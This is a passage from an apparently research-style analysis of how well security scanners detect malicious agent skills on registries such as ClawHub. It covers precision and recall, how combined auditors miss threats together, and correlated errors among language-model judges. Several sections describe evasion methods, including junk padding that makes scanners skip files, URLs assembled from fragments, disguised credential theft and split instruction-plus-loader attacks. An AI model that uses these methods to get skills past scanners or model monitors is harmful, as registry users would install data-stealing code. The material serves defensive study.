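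Xiong and Zhang kept only skills whose current version matched, file for file, a copy in an archive from 20 March, to make sure the annotators read the same files the scanners had checked. This left 276 skills. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154. Xiong and Zhang sampled 80 of the flagged skills and 100 of the unflagged ones, then weighted the results to represent all 276.

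| Scanner | Precision (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) |
| Static analysis | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) |

Specificity is the share of skills not flagged by the annotators that the scanner also left unflagged, or 100% minus the false positive rate. The language-model scanner found far more of the skills that the annotators flagged than the other two scanners did. Its precision was not clearly different from that of static analysis, because the intervals overlap widely.

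The annotators flagged other kinds of concern as well as malware, so these figures don't measure how well the scanners detect malware. The weighted results imply that about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a flag, whereas ClawScan rated only 0.3% of the registry malicious. VirusTotal could detect all the malware in the pool and still have low recall when measured against the annotators' flags.

The 39% is also a baseline for judging precision, because it is the chance that a skill picked at random from the pool deserved a flag. A VirusTotal flag raised that chance to 51%, and a flag from static analysis raised it to 75%. The VirusTotal flag was therefore only a little informative for someone worried about all the problems the annotators considered.

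The annotators also flagged 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed, so the scanners together caught only about two-thirds of the skills that deserved a flag.

The results may not apply to the whole registry, because the 276 skills were all at least three months old and had not changed since March. The language-model scanner flagged about 35% of skills both in the pool and across the registry. VirusTotal flagged about 19% of the pool but only 8% of the registry, so its figures are the least safe to generalise.

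The human labels add uncertainty that the intervals don't include. Xiong and Zhang don't report how often the two annotators agreed before discussing their differences. Experts can disagree widely about whole skills. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded 75 medical research skills and gave the same grade to only 28. Their kappa was 0.27, even with partial credit for near agreement. Medical skills raise different questions from security audits, and the experts had not first practised on shared examples, so the ClawHub annotators may have agreed more often.

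### Five scanners and the surrounding repository

Scanners disagree on other registries too. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. For 27,111 of the skills on skills.sh, they had results from Agent Trust Hub, Snyk, Socket, Cisco's scanner and their own analyser based on GPT-5.3.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
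|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| Five | 33 |

All five scanners agreed on only 33 of the 8,402 flagged skills, but that is far more than chance would produce. If each scanner had flagged skills at random at its overall rate on skills.sh, the expected number of skills flagged by all five would be less than one.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many of the flags were false alarms because the scanners examined skills in isolation. A skill that opens network connections and runs commands may look alarming by itself but make sense inside a repository for a server-management tool. They tested this on skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analyser had rated as high risk. They excluded ClawHub, which doesn't link its skills to GitHub repositories, and sampled 3,000 of the remaining cases. They could download the repositories for 2,887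 of these.

A language model then judged how well each skill fitted its repository and whether the repository looked malicious. It could read up to 200 lines from the skill's main file and the project's README, and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. Of the 2,887 cases, 15 (0.5%) still looked suspicious. The analysis cost about one cent per skill.

Holzbauer and colleagues conclude that scanners can greatly overestimate how many skills are malicious. Their result suggests that many flagged skills have a plausible purpose, but it is weak evidence that the other 2,872 are safe.

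One weakness is the definition of "suspicious", which included a case only if the skill matched its repository, the repository looked suspicious, and it was not a security tool. A malicious skill in an unrelated, harmless-looking project would not count, even though the mismatch might be the best clue. In 121 cases, the skill fitted its repository poorly or the project was new or little used, but this alone did not make a case suspicious.

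The manual check was also very small. Of 20 randomly chosen repositories, 18 were still available, and two reviewers judged all 18 benign. Even if the reviewers made no mistakes, up to about 15% of the 2,887 cases, or roughly 440, could still be malicious. The sample was unlikely to include any of the 15 suspicious cases, so it could not show whether those were malicious. The researchers did not run the filter on repositories already known to contain malicious skills, so its recall is unknown.

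Attackers can also exploit a good repository's reputation. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign, discovered by AIR Security, in which attackers published copies of popular skills altered to install a data-stealing program. On 26 November, 487 public repositories still contained the malicious files. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attackers had changed those 20 using a stolen access token. Such projects have genuine histories and documentation, so a filter that relies on these could clear the malicious skill, especially if the filter reads only a few hundred lines.

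### Scope, names, thresholds and error

Two scanners can give different results because they look for different problems, describe the same problem differently or require different amounts of evidence, or because at least one of them is wrong. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence for separating these causes. They mapped the scanners' risk categories to a shared set of terms for where a threat comes from, how it works and what harm it causes.

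They used these terms to compare reports from SkillSpector, Snyk, Socket and Agent Trust Hub on 386 marketplace skills. They also compared Cisco's scanner, SkillSpector and the rule-based scanner Caterpillar on 317 malicious skills from MalSkillBench. They counted each way a threat could work, such as running code or hiding instructions, once per skill, no matter how many scanners reported it. In 79.9% of cases in the marketplace set and 82.4% in the malicious set, only one scanner reported the threat working that way.

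Scanners may disagree because they look for different problems. This is clearest on ClawHub, where a scanner that looks for known malware should often disagree with one that looks for excessive authority. In Gao and colleagues' marketplace set, at least one of SkillSpector and Snyk described how a threat worked for 206 skills, but only one of them did so for 147 of those skills. Different scope may explain many of these cases, but the other scanner may also have required stronger evidence or missed the problem.

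SkillSpector and Snyk both described a threat in the other 59 skills, but for 37 of these their descriptions had nothing in common. This may partly reflect different names for the same problem. That definitely happened with one skill in the malicious set, which told the agent to download a script from the internet and run it immediately. Cisco's scanner called this a supply chain attack, while Caterpillar called it data exfiltration. Both had found the same command, but Gao and colleagues' mapping counted them as reporting different things. The figures of 79.9% and 82.4% therefore overstate how often the scanners found different problems.

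A scanner can also use the same name for several problems. Cisco's scanner reported data exfiltration three times in a skill called botroast. It flagged a task that collected data every 24 hours, access to the whole workspace, and a command that sent personal files to an outside service. A registry that merged findings by name would lose these differences.

**Thresholds.** Scanners may detect a similar weakness but differ on whether it justifies a warning. Researchers can create the same kind of disagreement when they turn a scanner's output into a yes-or-no verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues used a separate set of skills to tune how many alerts would count as a flag. At that threshold, Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 33 of 60 harmless ones. The median skill in both groups had one alert, so the number of alerts did little to separate them.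 A lower threshold would have caught more attacks but produced more false alarms.

In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged only 10 of 65 malicious skills and none of 13 harmless ones. The two studies used different skills and may have configured the scanner differently, so thresholds can't explain the whole gap. But someone who knew only that Cisco's scanner had flagged a skill would not know which study's results to expect from it.

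To identify errors, researchers need to know which skills are bad. For 80 of the 317 skills in Gao and colleagues' malicious set, neither SkillSpector nor Caterpillar described how the threat worked, but Cisco's scanner did for at least 71 of them. Some of SkillSpector's and Caterpillar's findings may have been too vague to map to a mechanism, but many of these cases are probably misses. All three scanners were given only each skill's SKILL.md file, and Caterpillar ran without a language model, so they might do better in normal use.

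These causes can occur together. For the voice-message skill in the first section, Snyk and SkillSpector emphasised different problems, used different names and reached opposite decisions. Socket and Agent Trust Hub reported nothing about the access token, which may have been outside their scope, or they may have missed it.

### Why low overlap is ambiguous

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree on ClawHub because they detect distinct risks, not because they are deficient. The scanners plausibly do detect distinct risks, but the data can't rule out that deficiencies also contribute to the disagreement, because nobody knows which flags are correct.

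Zero overlap between two scanners' results doesn't show how many bad skills they caught. Suppose a registry contains 50 bad skills, and two scanners each flag 25 skills, with none in common. Together they may have caught all 50 bad skills, or they may have flagged 50 harmless ones and caught nothing.

According to Xiong and Zhang's labels for ClawHub skills, the scanners' flags were right more often than random guesses would be. But nearly a quarter of the skills that every scanner passed deserved a flag, so even using all of the scanners together would miss some.

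Agreement among scanners does not guarantee that a skill is safe either. Unit 42 found a ClawHub skill called omnicogg that tried to install malware through a command at the start of its README file. The attacker had added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after the command, apparently because many scanners skip very large files. A screenshot of the skill's audit page shows passes from ClawScan, static analysis and VirusTotal, although Unit 42 also says that ClawScan's review was still under way in mid-May. ThreatRoundup reports that one of the altered skills was still on skills.sh with passes from three separate audits.

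To find out what a scanner adds, a registry would need a set of labelled skills and would have to count the correct flags and the false alarms that only that scanner raised. Xiong and Zhang's sample contains every combination of scanner flags, but it has only 80 flagged skills across seven combinations, which is too few skills to give a reliable answer for each scanner.

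## Combining audit stages: missed threats and false alarms

When a registry uses several auditors, its users want to know how many bad skills get past all of them. Its staff also need to know how many harmless skills the auditors hold up in total. Both numbers depend on each auditor's error rates, the rule for combining their results into one verdict, and how often the auditors make the same mistakes.

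### Three rules for combining results

Suppose two auditors examine the same skills. Their recalls are r₁ and r₂, their miss rates are m₁ = 1 − r₁ and m₂ = 1 − r₂, and their false positive rates are f₁ and f₂. If one auditor's mistakes don't help predict the other's, the mistakes are independent and we can multiply the rates.

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either auditor flags | 1 − m₁m₂ | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
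| Flag only if both flag | r₁r₂ | f₁f₂ |
| Filter first, then a judge that may overturn | r₁u | f₁v |

In the last row, the judge receives only the skills that the filter flagged. It upholds a share u of the flags on bad skills and a share v of the flags on harmless ones.

Suppose two auditors make independent errors, and each has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Flagging a skill when either auditor flags it gives 99% recall and a 19% false positive rate. Flagging it only when both do gives 81% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Neither rule improves on a single auditor in both rates, so a registry has to decide whether missed threats or false alarms are more harmful.

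Running a filter and then a judge gives the same result as flagging only the skills that both flag, provided the judge would have reached the same verdicts without the filter's report. In practice the judge often reads that report first, which could change its verdicts. This arrangement mainly saves money, because an expensive model reads only the skills that a cheap filter flagged, but its recall can never exceed the filter's, however good the judge is.

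ClawScan, ClawHub's final stage, avoids this limit because it examines every skill along with the scanners' results. About a fifth of the skills it rated suspicious had passed every scanner.

### When auditors miss the same skills

Real auditors' mistakes are rarely independent. The exact share of bad skills that both auditors miss is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + c,

where c is the covariance of their misses. It is positive if the auditors tend to miss the same skills and negative if they tend to miss different ones. It can also be written as c = ρ√(m₁r₁m₂r₂), where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

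If two auditors each miss 10% of bad skills and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of bad skills. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.045, which raises the share that both miss to 5.5%. When one auditor misses a bad skill, the other then has a 55% chance of missing it too, instead of 10%.

False alarms have their own covariance, which works the same way. The table shows what happens if both correlations are 0.5.

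| Rule | Recall, independent | Recall, correlated | False positive rate, independent | False positive rate, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either flags | 99% | 94.5% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Flag only if both flag | 81% | 85.5% | 1% | 5.5% |

Threats that both auditors miss mostly hurt a registry that flags a skill if either auditor does, since it relies on one auditor to catch what the other misses. False alarms that both raise mostly hurt a registry that requires both flags, since it relies on one auditor to clear skills the other wrongly flags.

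### Why independent work doesn't give independent mistakes

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that they generally won't, even if the teams never communicate. Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

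mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the joint failure rate if the two failures are independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so any variation in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above the product of the two failure rates.

The same reasoning applies to auditors. Suppose a registry receives 1,100 bad skills, of which 900 are easy to catch and 200 are hard. Two auditors catch every easy one, and each has an independent 55% chance of missing any hard one. Each auditor then misses about 110 skills, or 10% of the total. About 60 hard skills (30% of them) get past both auditors, which is 5.5% of the total. This is the same joint miss rate as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, even though the auditors share no code and never see each other's results.

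The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail about 0.003% of the time. But because a few inputs are much harder than the rest, both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

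Attackers also influence how many of an audit's inputs are hard. If they learned to write only the hard kind of skill, each auditor in the invented registry would miss 55% of the attacks, and about 30% would get past both, even though neither auditor had changed.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, so an input can be hard for one team and easy for another. The covariance between the two teams' difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. For example, suppose half of all attacks are in code and half in instructions. One auditor misses 20% of the attacks in instructions and none in code, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but together they miss none.

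That is the best argument for combining different kinds of scanner, but it has limits. Some skills split an attack between instructions that have the agent download a file and a harmless-looking script that then loads it. Guo and colleagues conclude that combining a code scanner with a prompt-injection detector doesn't reveal how the two parts work together. A very different auditor may also be so much worse that it adds little. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two programs written with one good method can outperform a pair written with different methods if the second method is poor enough.

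### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been tested extensively.

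Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests, eight failed. The published test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, about 126 tests would have had shared failures.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but unreliable with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct.

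Programs that shared a fault did not always fail on the same tests. The four programs with the cosine fault each failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. Two audit models with a similar weakness may also miss different skills, so only a count of the skills that both miss can show how much the weakness matters.

Using several versions helped in this experiment, even though the experiment is often cited as evidence against doing so. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs, deciding by majority, were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton partly repeated the experiment with a different problem, also found that failures were not independent,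 and later showed that several versions can still be worthwhile.

If a registry flags a skill whenever either of two auditors does, adding the second auditor will usually raise recall. To measure the increase, the registry has to count the bad skills that both auditors miss, because it can't calculate the increase from their separate scores.

### ClawHub's three scanners together

Xiong and Zhang report enough about ClawHub to make that count, but they don't give a combined recall. As described in the previous section, they compared the registry's language-model scanner, static analysis and VirusTotal with human labels and weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

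The first step is to find N, the number of the 276 that should have been flagged. The language-model scanner had 61.1% recall, so it raised 0.611N correct flags. Its specificity was 81.3%, so it raised 0.187 × (276 − N) false flags. Its precision was 67.4%, which is consistent with the other two figures only if N is about 107. The published rates for static analysis and VirusTotal give the same answer.

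Of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged, an estimated 24.2% deserved a flag, so all three scanners missed about 37 of the 107.

| Skills in the pool | Total | Deserved a flag | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the language-model scanner | 97 | 65 | 32 |
| Flagged by at least one of the three | 122 | 70 | 52 |
| Flagged by none | 154 | 37 | 117 |

The three scanners have a combined recall of about 65% (70 of 107), compared with 61% for the language-model scanner alone. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed the same skill about 23% of the time (0.389 × 0.783 × 0.749), for a combined recall of 77%. The actual recall was lower because the scanners tended to miss the same skills. A single covariance can't describe this gap because it depends on how all three sets of misses overlap.

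Static analysis and VirusTotal together flagged about 25 skills that the language-model scanner had passed. Only four or five of them should have been flagged, and the other 20 or so were false alarms. About 23% of all the skills that the language-model scanner had passed should have been flagged, so a random selection of 25 would have included about six such skills. The two extra scanners therefore seem to have done no better than chance at finding skills that the language-model scanner had wrongly passed.

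The scanners' flags overlap little across the registry, but their correct flags in the pool overlapped a good deal. The three scanners raised about 115 correct flags in total, and these covered only 70 of the 107 skills.

These estimates come from a small sample. The rough 95% interval for the combined recall is about 56% to 74%, ignoring how the researchers grouped the skills before sampling. The number of extra correct flags is even less certain. If the sample was spread evenly, annotators read only about 16 of the 25 skills in question, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to about ten. The finding that the extra scanners did no better than chance is therefore tentative, but there is stronger evidence that they added little to recall, because even ten extra correct flags would raise it by only about nine percentage points.

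The annotators flagged more than malware, so VirusTotal may still be worth keeping just to detect malware. A registry that dropped it because of this calculation might lose its best protection against a known campaign.

The choice of rule would greatly affect the workload. All three scanners gave a clear result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, and all three flagged only 446. At ten minutes per skill, a person would need about 4,000 hours to review the first group and 74 hours for the second. But requiring all three flags would catch no more threats than the weakest scanner catches alone, so recall in the pool could not exceed static analysis's 22%.

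### Review queues when bad skills are rare

As earlier examples showed, precision falls as bad skills become rarer. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

ClawScan labelled 0.3% of skills malicious in the snapshot by Koc and colleagues. If the same share of the 68,096 skills that ClawHub listed in July were malicious, there would be about 204 malicious skills. Sentry's full scanner, with 98.4% recall and a 23.4% false positive rate, would catch 201 of them and miss three, but it would also flag about 15,900 harmless skills. Its precision would be about 1.2%, the one correct flag in 80 mentioned earlier.

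The prevalence and the false positive rate are both uncertain, but even halving the false positive rate would raise precision to only about 2.4%.

At March's rate of about 850 new listings a day, the scanner would flag about 200 skills a day, two or three of them malicious. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours a day, or at least four full-time reviewers. Ten minutes may be too little. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), security researchers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill they labelled. At that pace, the work would take six to 13 reviewers.

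Each reviewer would read for about 13 hours, on average, before reaching a malicious skill. The reviewers act as the judge in a filter-and-judge pipeline, so each malicious skill they miss lowers its recall. If they recognised only 60% of the malicious skills in the queue, the pipeline's recall would fall from 98.4% to 59%.

A second automatic stage could shorten the queue, but it would have to be very good at rejecting false alarms. For half of the remaining flags to be correct, the combined false positive rate has to be about as low as the prevalence, which is roughly 0.3% here. To reach that rate, a judge that upheld 95% of Sentry's correct flags would have to dismiss almost 99% of its false ones.

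Requiring flags from two scanners helps less when the scanners tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a second scanner had the same error rates as Sentry's. If the two scanners' mistakes were independent, about 5% of the skills that both flagged would be malicious. If the correlation were 0.5 for misses and 0.5 for false alarms, the figure would be about 2%. Their false alarms would probably be somewhat correlated, because many scanners would flag a harmless skill that installs programs and reads access tokens.

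To reduce the number of flags people must review, a registry could block skills automatically only when a very precise stage flags them, warn users about broader risks, and reserve human reviewers for disputed skills with many users or extensive access. However, a malicious skill that received only a warning would remain available to anyone who ignored it.

### SkillScan's threshold for overturning a finding

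Liu, Wang and colleagues built a pipeline called SkillScan, which is unrelated to a rule-based scanner of the same name. The pipeline combines two of the rules described above. A skill becomes a candidate if either a static scanner or LLM Guard, a set of ten smaller checks, reports a problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads each candidate in full and returns a verdict with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

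The pipeline makes it harder to clear a skill than to confirm a problem. The model needs a confidence of 0.6 to confirm a finding, but 0.8 to overturn one from the static scanner. If it calls a skill harmless with a confidence of 0.7, for example, the static finding stands. The researchers chose these thresholds because they preferred false alarms to missed vulnerabilities.

The pipeline processed 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. The early stages produced 12,847 candidates, but both tools flagged only 128 of them. The model confirmed 8,126 candidates, or 26.1% of all the skills, with enough confidence for them to count.

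Two researchers labelled 200 skills from the same collection, separate from those used to develop and tune the rules. Without seeing the pipeline's results, they classed 63 as vulnerable. Against these labels, the static scanner alone had 91.2% recall and 71.4% precision, while the full pipeline had 82.5% recall and 86.7% precision. The later stages removed about 15 of the static scanner's 23 false alarms but lost five or six vulnerable skills that it had found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The result seems at odds with the researchers' stated preference for avoiding misses, since the judge made the pipeline miss more.

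Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the higher threshold reduced the misses caused by the model by 23% on the same 200 skills. There were so few misses in total that this can't be more than about three skills, so it is weak evidence that 0.8 is the right threshold. The score is also the model's own estimate of its confidence, so 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right 80% of the time.

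A judge's verdict on a case near the threshold can also change between runs. When the researchers ran the model three times on all the candidates, it gave the same verdict each time for 94.5% of them. With three differently worded prompts, agreement was 91.0%. They therefore estimate that between 23% and 30% of the skills were vulnerable, and recommend relying more on the static rules where results need to be reproducible.

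The pipeline missed 11 vulnerable skills. Some built a web address from fragments so that no rule would match it, some described a harmful action in innocent-sounding words, and some contained code that ran only under certain conditions. Several kinds of auditor would find such skills hard to detect, which is the situation Eckhardt and Lee's model describes.

### SkillSieve's jury of models

*SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) uses three layers and reports the errors after each one, so readers can see what each contributes. The first layer applies fixed rules to a skill's text, code and metadata to calculate a risk score. Skills that score below 0.3 pass without further checks.

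In the second layer, the model Kimi 2.5 answers four separate questions about each remaining skill: whether its instructions match its stated purpose, whether its permissions are necessary, whether it conceals anything, and whether its files are consistent with one another. The pipeline combines the four answers into a weighted score and sends skills that score at least 0.4 to a jury of three models from different companies (GLM-5.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1).

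The jurors vote separately, and a unanimous vote is final. If they disagree, they read one another's evidence and vote again. Two votes for "malicious" are then enough to flag the skill. If only one juror votes "malicious", the pipeline still holds the skill and sends it to a person. A skill therefore passes the jury only if all three models vote "safe".

Hou and Yang tested the pipeline on 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills, all with human-reviewed labels.

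| Layers used | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 100% | 106 | 31.6% | 34.2% |
| Rules and four questions | 100% | 28 | 8.4% | 66.3% |
| All three layers | 94.5% | 5 | 1.5% | 91.2% |

The four questions removed 78 false alarms without dismissing any malicious skills. The jury removed 23 of the remaining 28 but also dismissed three malicious skills. If only 0.3% of skills were malicious, precision would rise from about 1% after the rules to 3.5% after the questions and 16% after the jury. The final queue would be far more manageable, with about one flag in six correct instead of one in 80.

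That estimate may be too low. The rules flagged 31.6% of the harmless skills in the benchmark but only 13.9% of all 49,592 skills in a copy of ClawHub's archive, so the benchmark's harmless skills probably looked more suspicious than most. The full pipeline costs an average of $0.006 per skill, so cost is a smaller problem than review time.

The rules' perfect recall is weaker evidence than it appears because Hou and Yang chose the 0.3 threshold using the same benchmark. The lowest-scoring malicious skill in that benchmark scored 0.35, so the rules could not have missed any. Even on a fresh test, catching all 55 would be consistent with missing up to about 5% of such skills. Neither the model nor the jury examined the 42,721 skills in the archive that the rules passed.

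An attacker may not need to change much to get past the first layer. In a separate test, Hou and Yang disguised credential theft in five ways, and the pipeline detected all 100 examples. But the encoded-text example they analyse in detail scored only 0.35 on the rules. A version that triggered slightly weaker rules could score below 0.3 and pass as safe without any model checking it.

The jury's cautious rule flagged four skills that had one vote for "malicious" and two for "safe". One of them, grok-scraper, was malicious, and the other three were false alarms, out of five in total. A simple majority vote would have passed all four. The cautious rule seems worth the extra false alarms for a registry with someone available to review the disputed skills.

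The three malicious skills that the jury missed are more troubling, because all three models must have called each of them safe. The jurors agreed at the first vote on 76 of the 83 skills they saw, and the published vote counts show that none of them could have missed more than ten of the 55 malicious skills at that vote. If each juror had missed ten, and their misses had been independent, the average number of skills missed by all three would have been about a third of one, rather than the three they actually missed.

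The debate may be part of the explanation. Jurors came to agree on three of the seven disputed skills, but Hou and Yang don't report which verdict they reached, so some jurors may have talked others out of a correct vote. The jurors also read the evidence from the earlier layers before voting, which gave them a common starting point. Three skills are too few to distinguish these causes from a blind spot the models already shared.

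## When auditors share blind spots with each other and with the audited system

Three malicious skills are too few to show why SkillSieve's jurors failed together. Outside security, researchers have much more data on how models err together, mostly from exam questions.

An auditor can also share blind spots with the system it audits, for example when the same model wrote the code under review or runs the agent that later follows the skill.

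### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
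|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

After accounting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, but only by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A registry that chose those two as auditors for variety might have gained almost nothing from the second.

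Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also doesn't transfer directly to audits. Two auditors that both pass a malicious skill have given the same wrong answer, so their score would always be 100%. A registry needs to know how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They call it CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

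CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what that chance would be if the models had the same accuracy but their errors were unrelated. CAPA is 0 if the models agree only as much as expected, and 1 if they always give the same answer with certainty.

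The calculation is simpler for auditors that only flag or pass a skill. In the earlier example, two auditors each miss 10% of bad skills, and both miss the same 5.5%. They both catch 85.5%, so they agree on 91% of the bad skills. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). CAPA is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The correlation between their misses is also 0.5, because the two measures are always equal when two such auditors are equally accurate.

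Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. In a preliminary analysis, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend doesn't arise just because accurate models miss only the hardest questions. All of these models are now old.

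Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer models on judging texts against written criteria, a task closer to auditing. They compared two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They examined the 84 cases on rating scales in which the decision model Jev was most confidently wrong. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these cases, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been unrelated. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 95% of Jev's errors.

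"Wrong" here means different from the human label, but people often disagreed with each other. Where several people had rated the same text, they were split on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Many of the repeated mistakes may therefore be reasonable answers to unclear questions. The excess was smaller on yes-or-no checks of a chatbot's health advice, which more closely resemble a flag-or-pass decision. The language models repeated 44% of the Decider's confident errors on those checks, compared with 25% expected.

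The highest published correlations between models' errors come from forecasting, and they are the least informative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

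Spiro calculates the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlated. If two forecasters each picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random and half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The models may well share mistakes, but a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 doesn't show that they do.

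### Joint misses on security tasks

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, described earlier, reports that eight models reviewed 265 code changes with known flaws and all eight missed 23 of the flaws. If the models' errors were unrelated, multiplying their separate miss rates would give an expected total of about 0.05 flaws missed by all eight, so the actual total was hundreds of times higher.

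According to the published figures, GPT-5.6 sol missed 117 flaws and its successor, GPT-6 sol, missed 63. They missed 59 of the same flaws, compared with the roughly 28 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

These counts don't show why the models fail together, since differences in difficulty alone can produce joint misses.

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran six skill scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, using up to three models per scanner. They then read the scanners' reports and logs to find out why each missed malicious skill got through. Two of the scanners, Skill Vetter and AI-Infra-Guard, have different developers, but both rely on an agent that reads the skill and decides what matters. In most of their misses, the scanner had noticed the malicious passage and then dismissed it.

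| Why the scanner dismissed the passage | Skill Vetter | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files contained no code that carried out the instruction | 92 | 90 |
| It saw no direct harm | 20 | 65 |
| It considered the problem one of quality or policy, or out of scope | 20 | 120 |
| It told the user to fix the problem before installing | 19 | – |
| It judged the behaviour legitimate | – | 20 |
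| It gave no reason | – | 29 |
| All dismissals | 151 of 177 misses | 324 of 412 misses |

The table counts a skill once for each model that missed it. More than half of Skill Vetter's misses, and over a fifth of AI-Infra-Guard's, came from the same mistaken assumption that an instruction is harmless unless the skill also contains code to carry it out.

The scanners' similar reasons for missing malicious skills don't prove that they missed the same ones, and the total numbers of misses don't show how many they shared. With the model Qwen3.6, Skill Vetter missed 62 malicious skills and Cisco's scanner missed 43. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about three misses, but the true number could be anywhere from none to 43.

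A scanner's design can also cause its stages to miss the same attack. SkillSpector instructs its model not to report patterns that its fixed rules are supposed to cover, so if the rules fail to match an attack of this kind, neither stage reports it. Yang and colleagues give this division of labour as one reason for the 134 misses in which neither stage identified the attack.

A miss that two scanners share in a single run is not necessarily a stable blind spot, because a scanner's verdict can change between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard three times with Qwen3.6 on a set of skills from public registries, its verdict changed on 64% of them.

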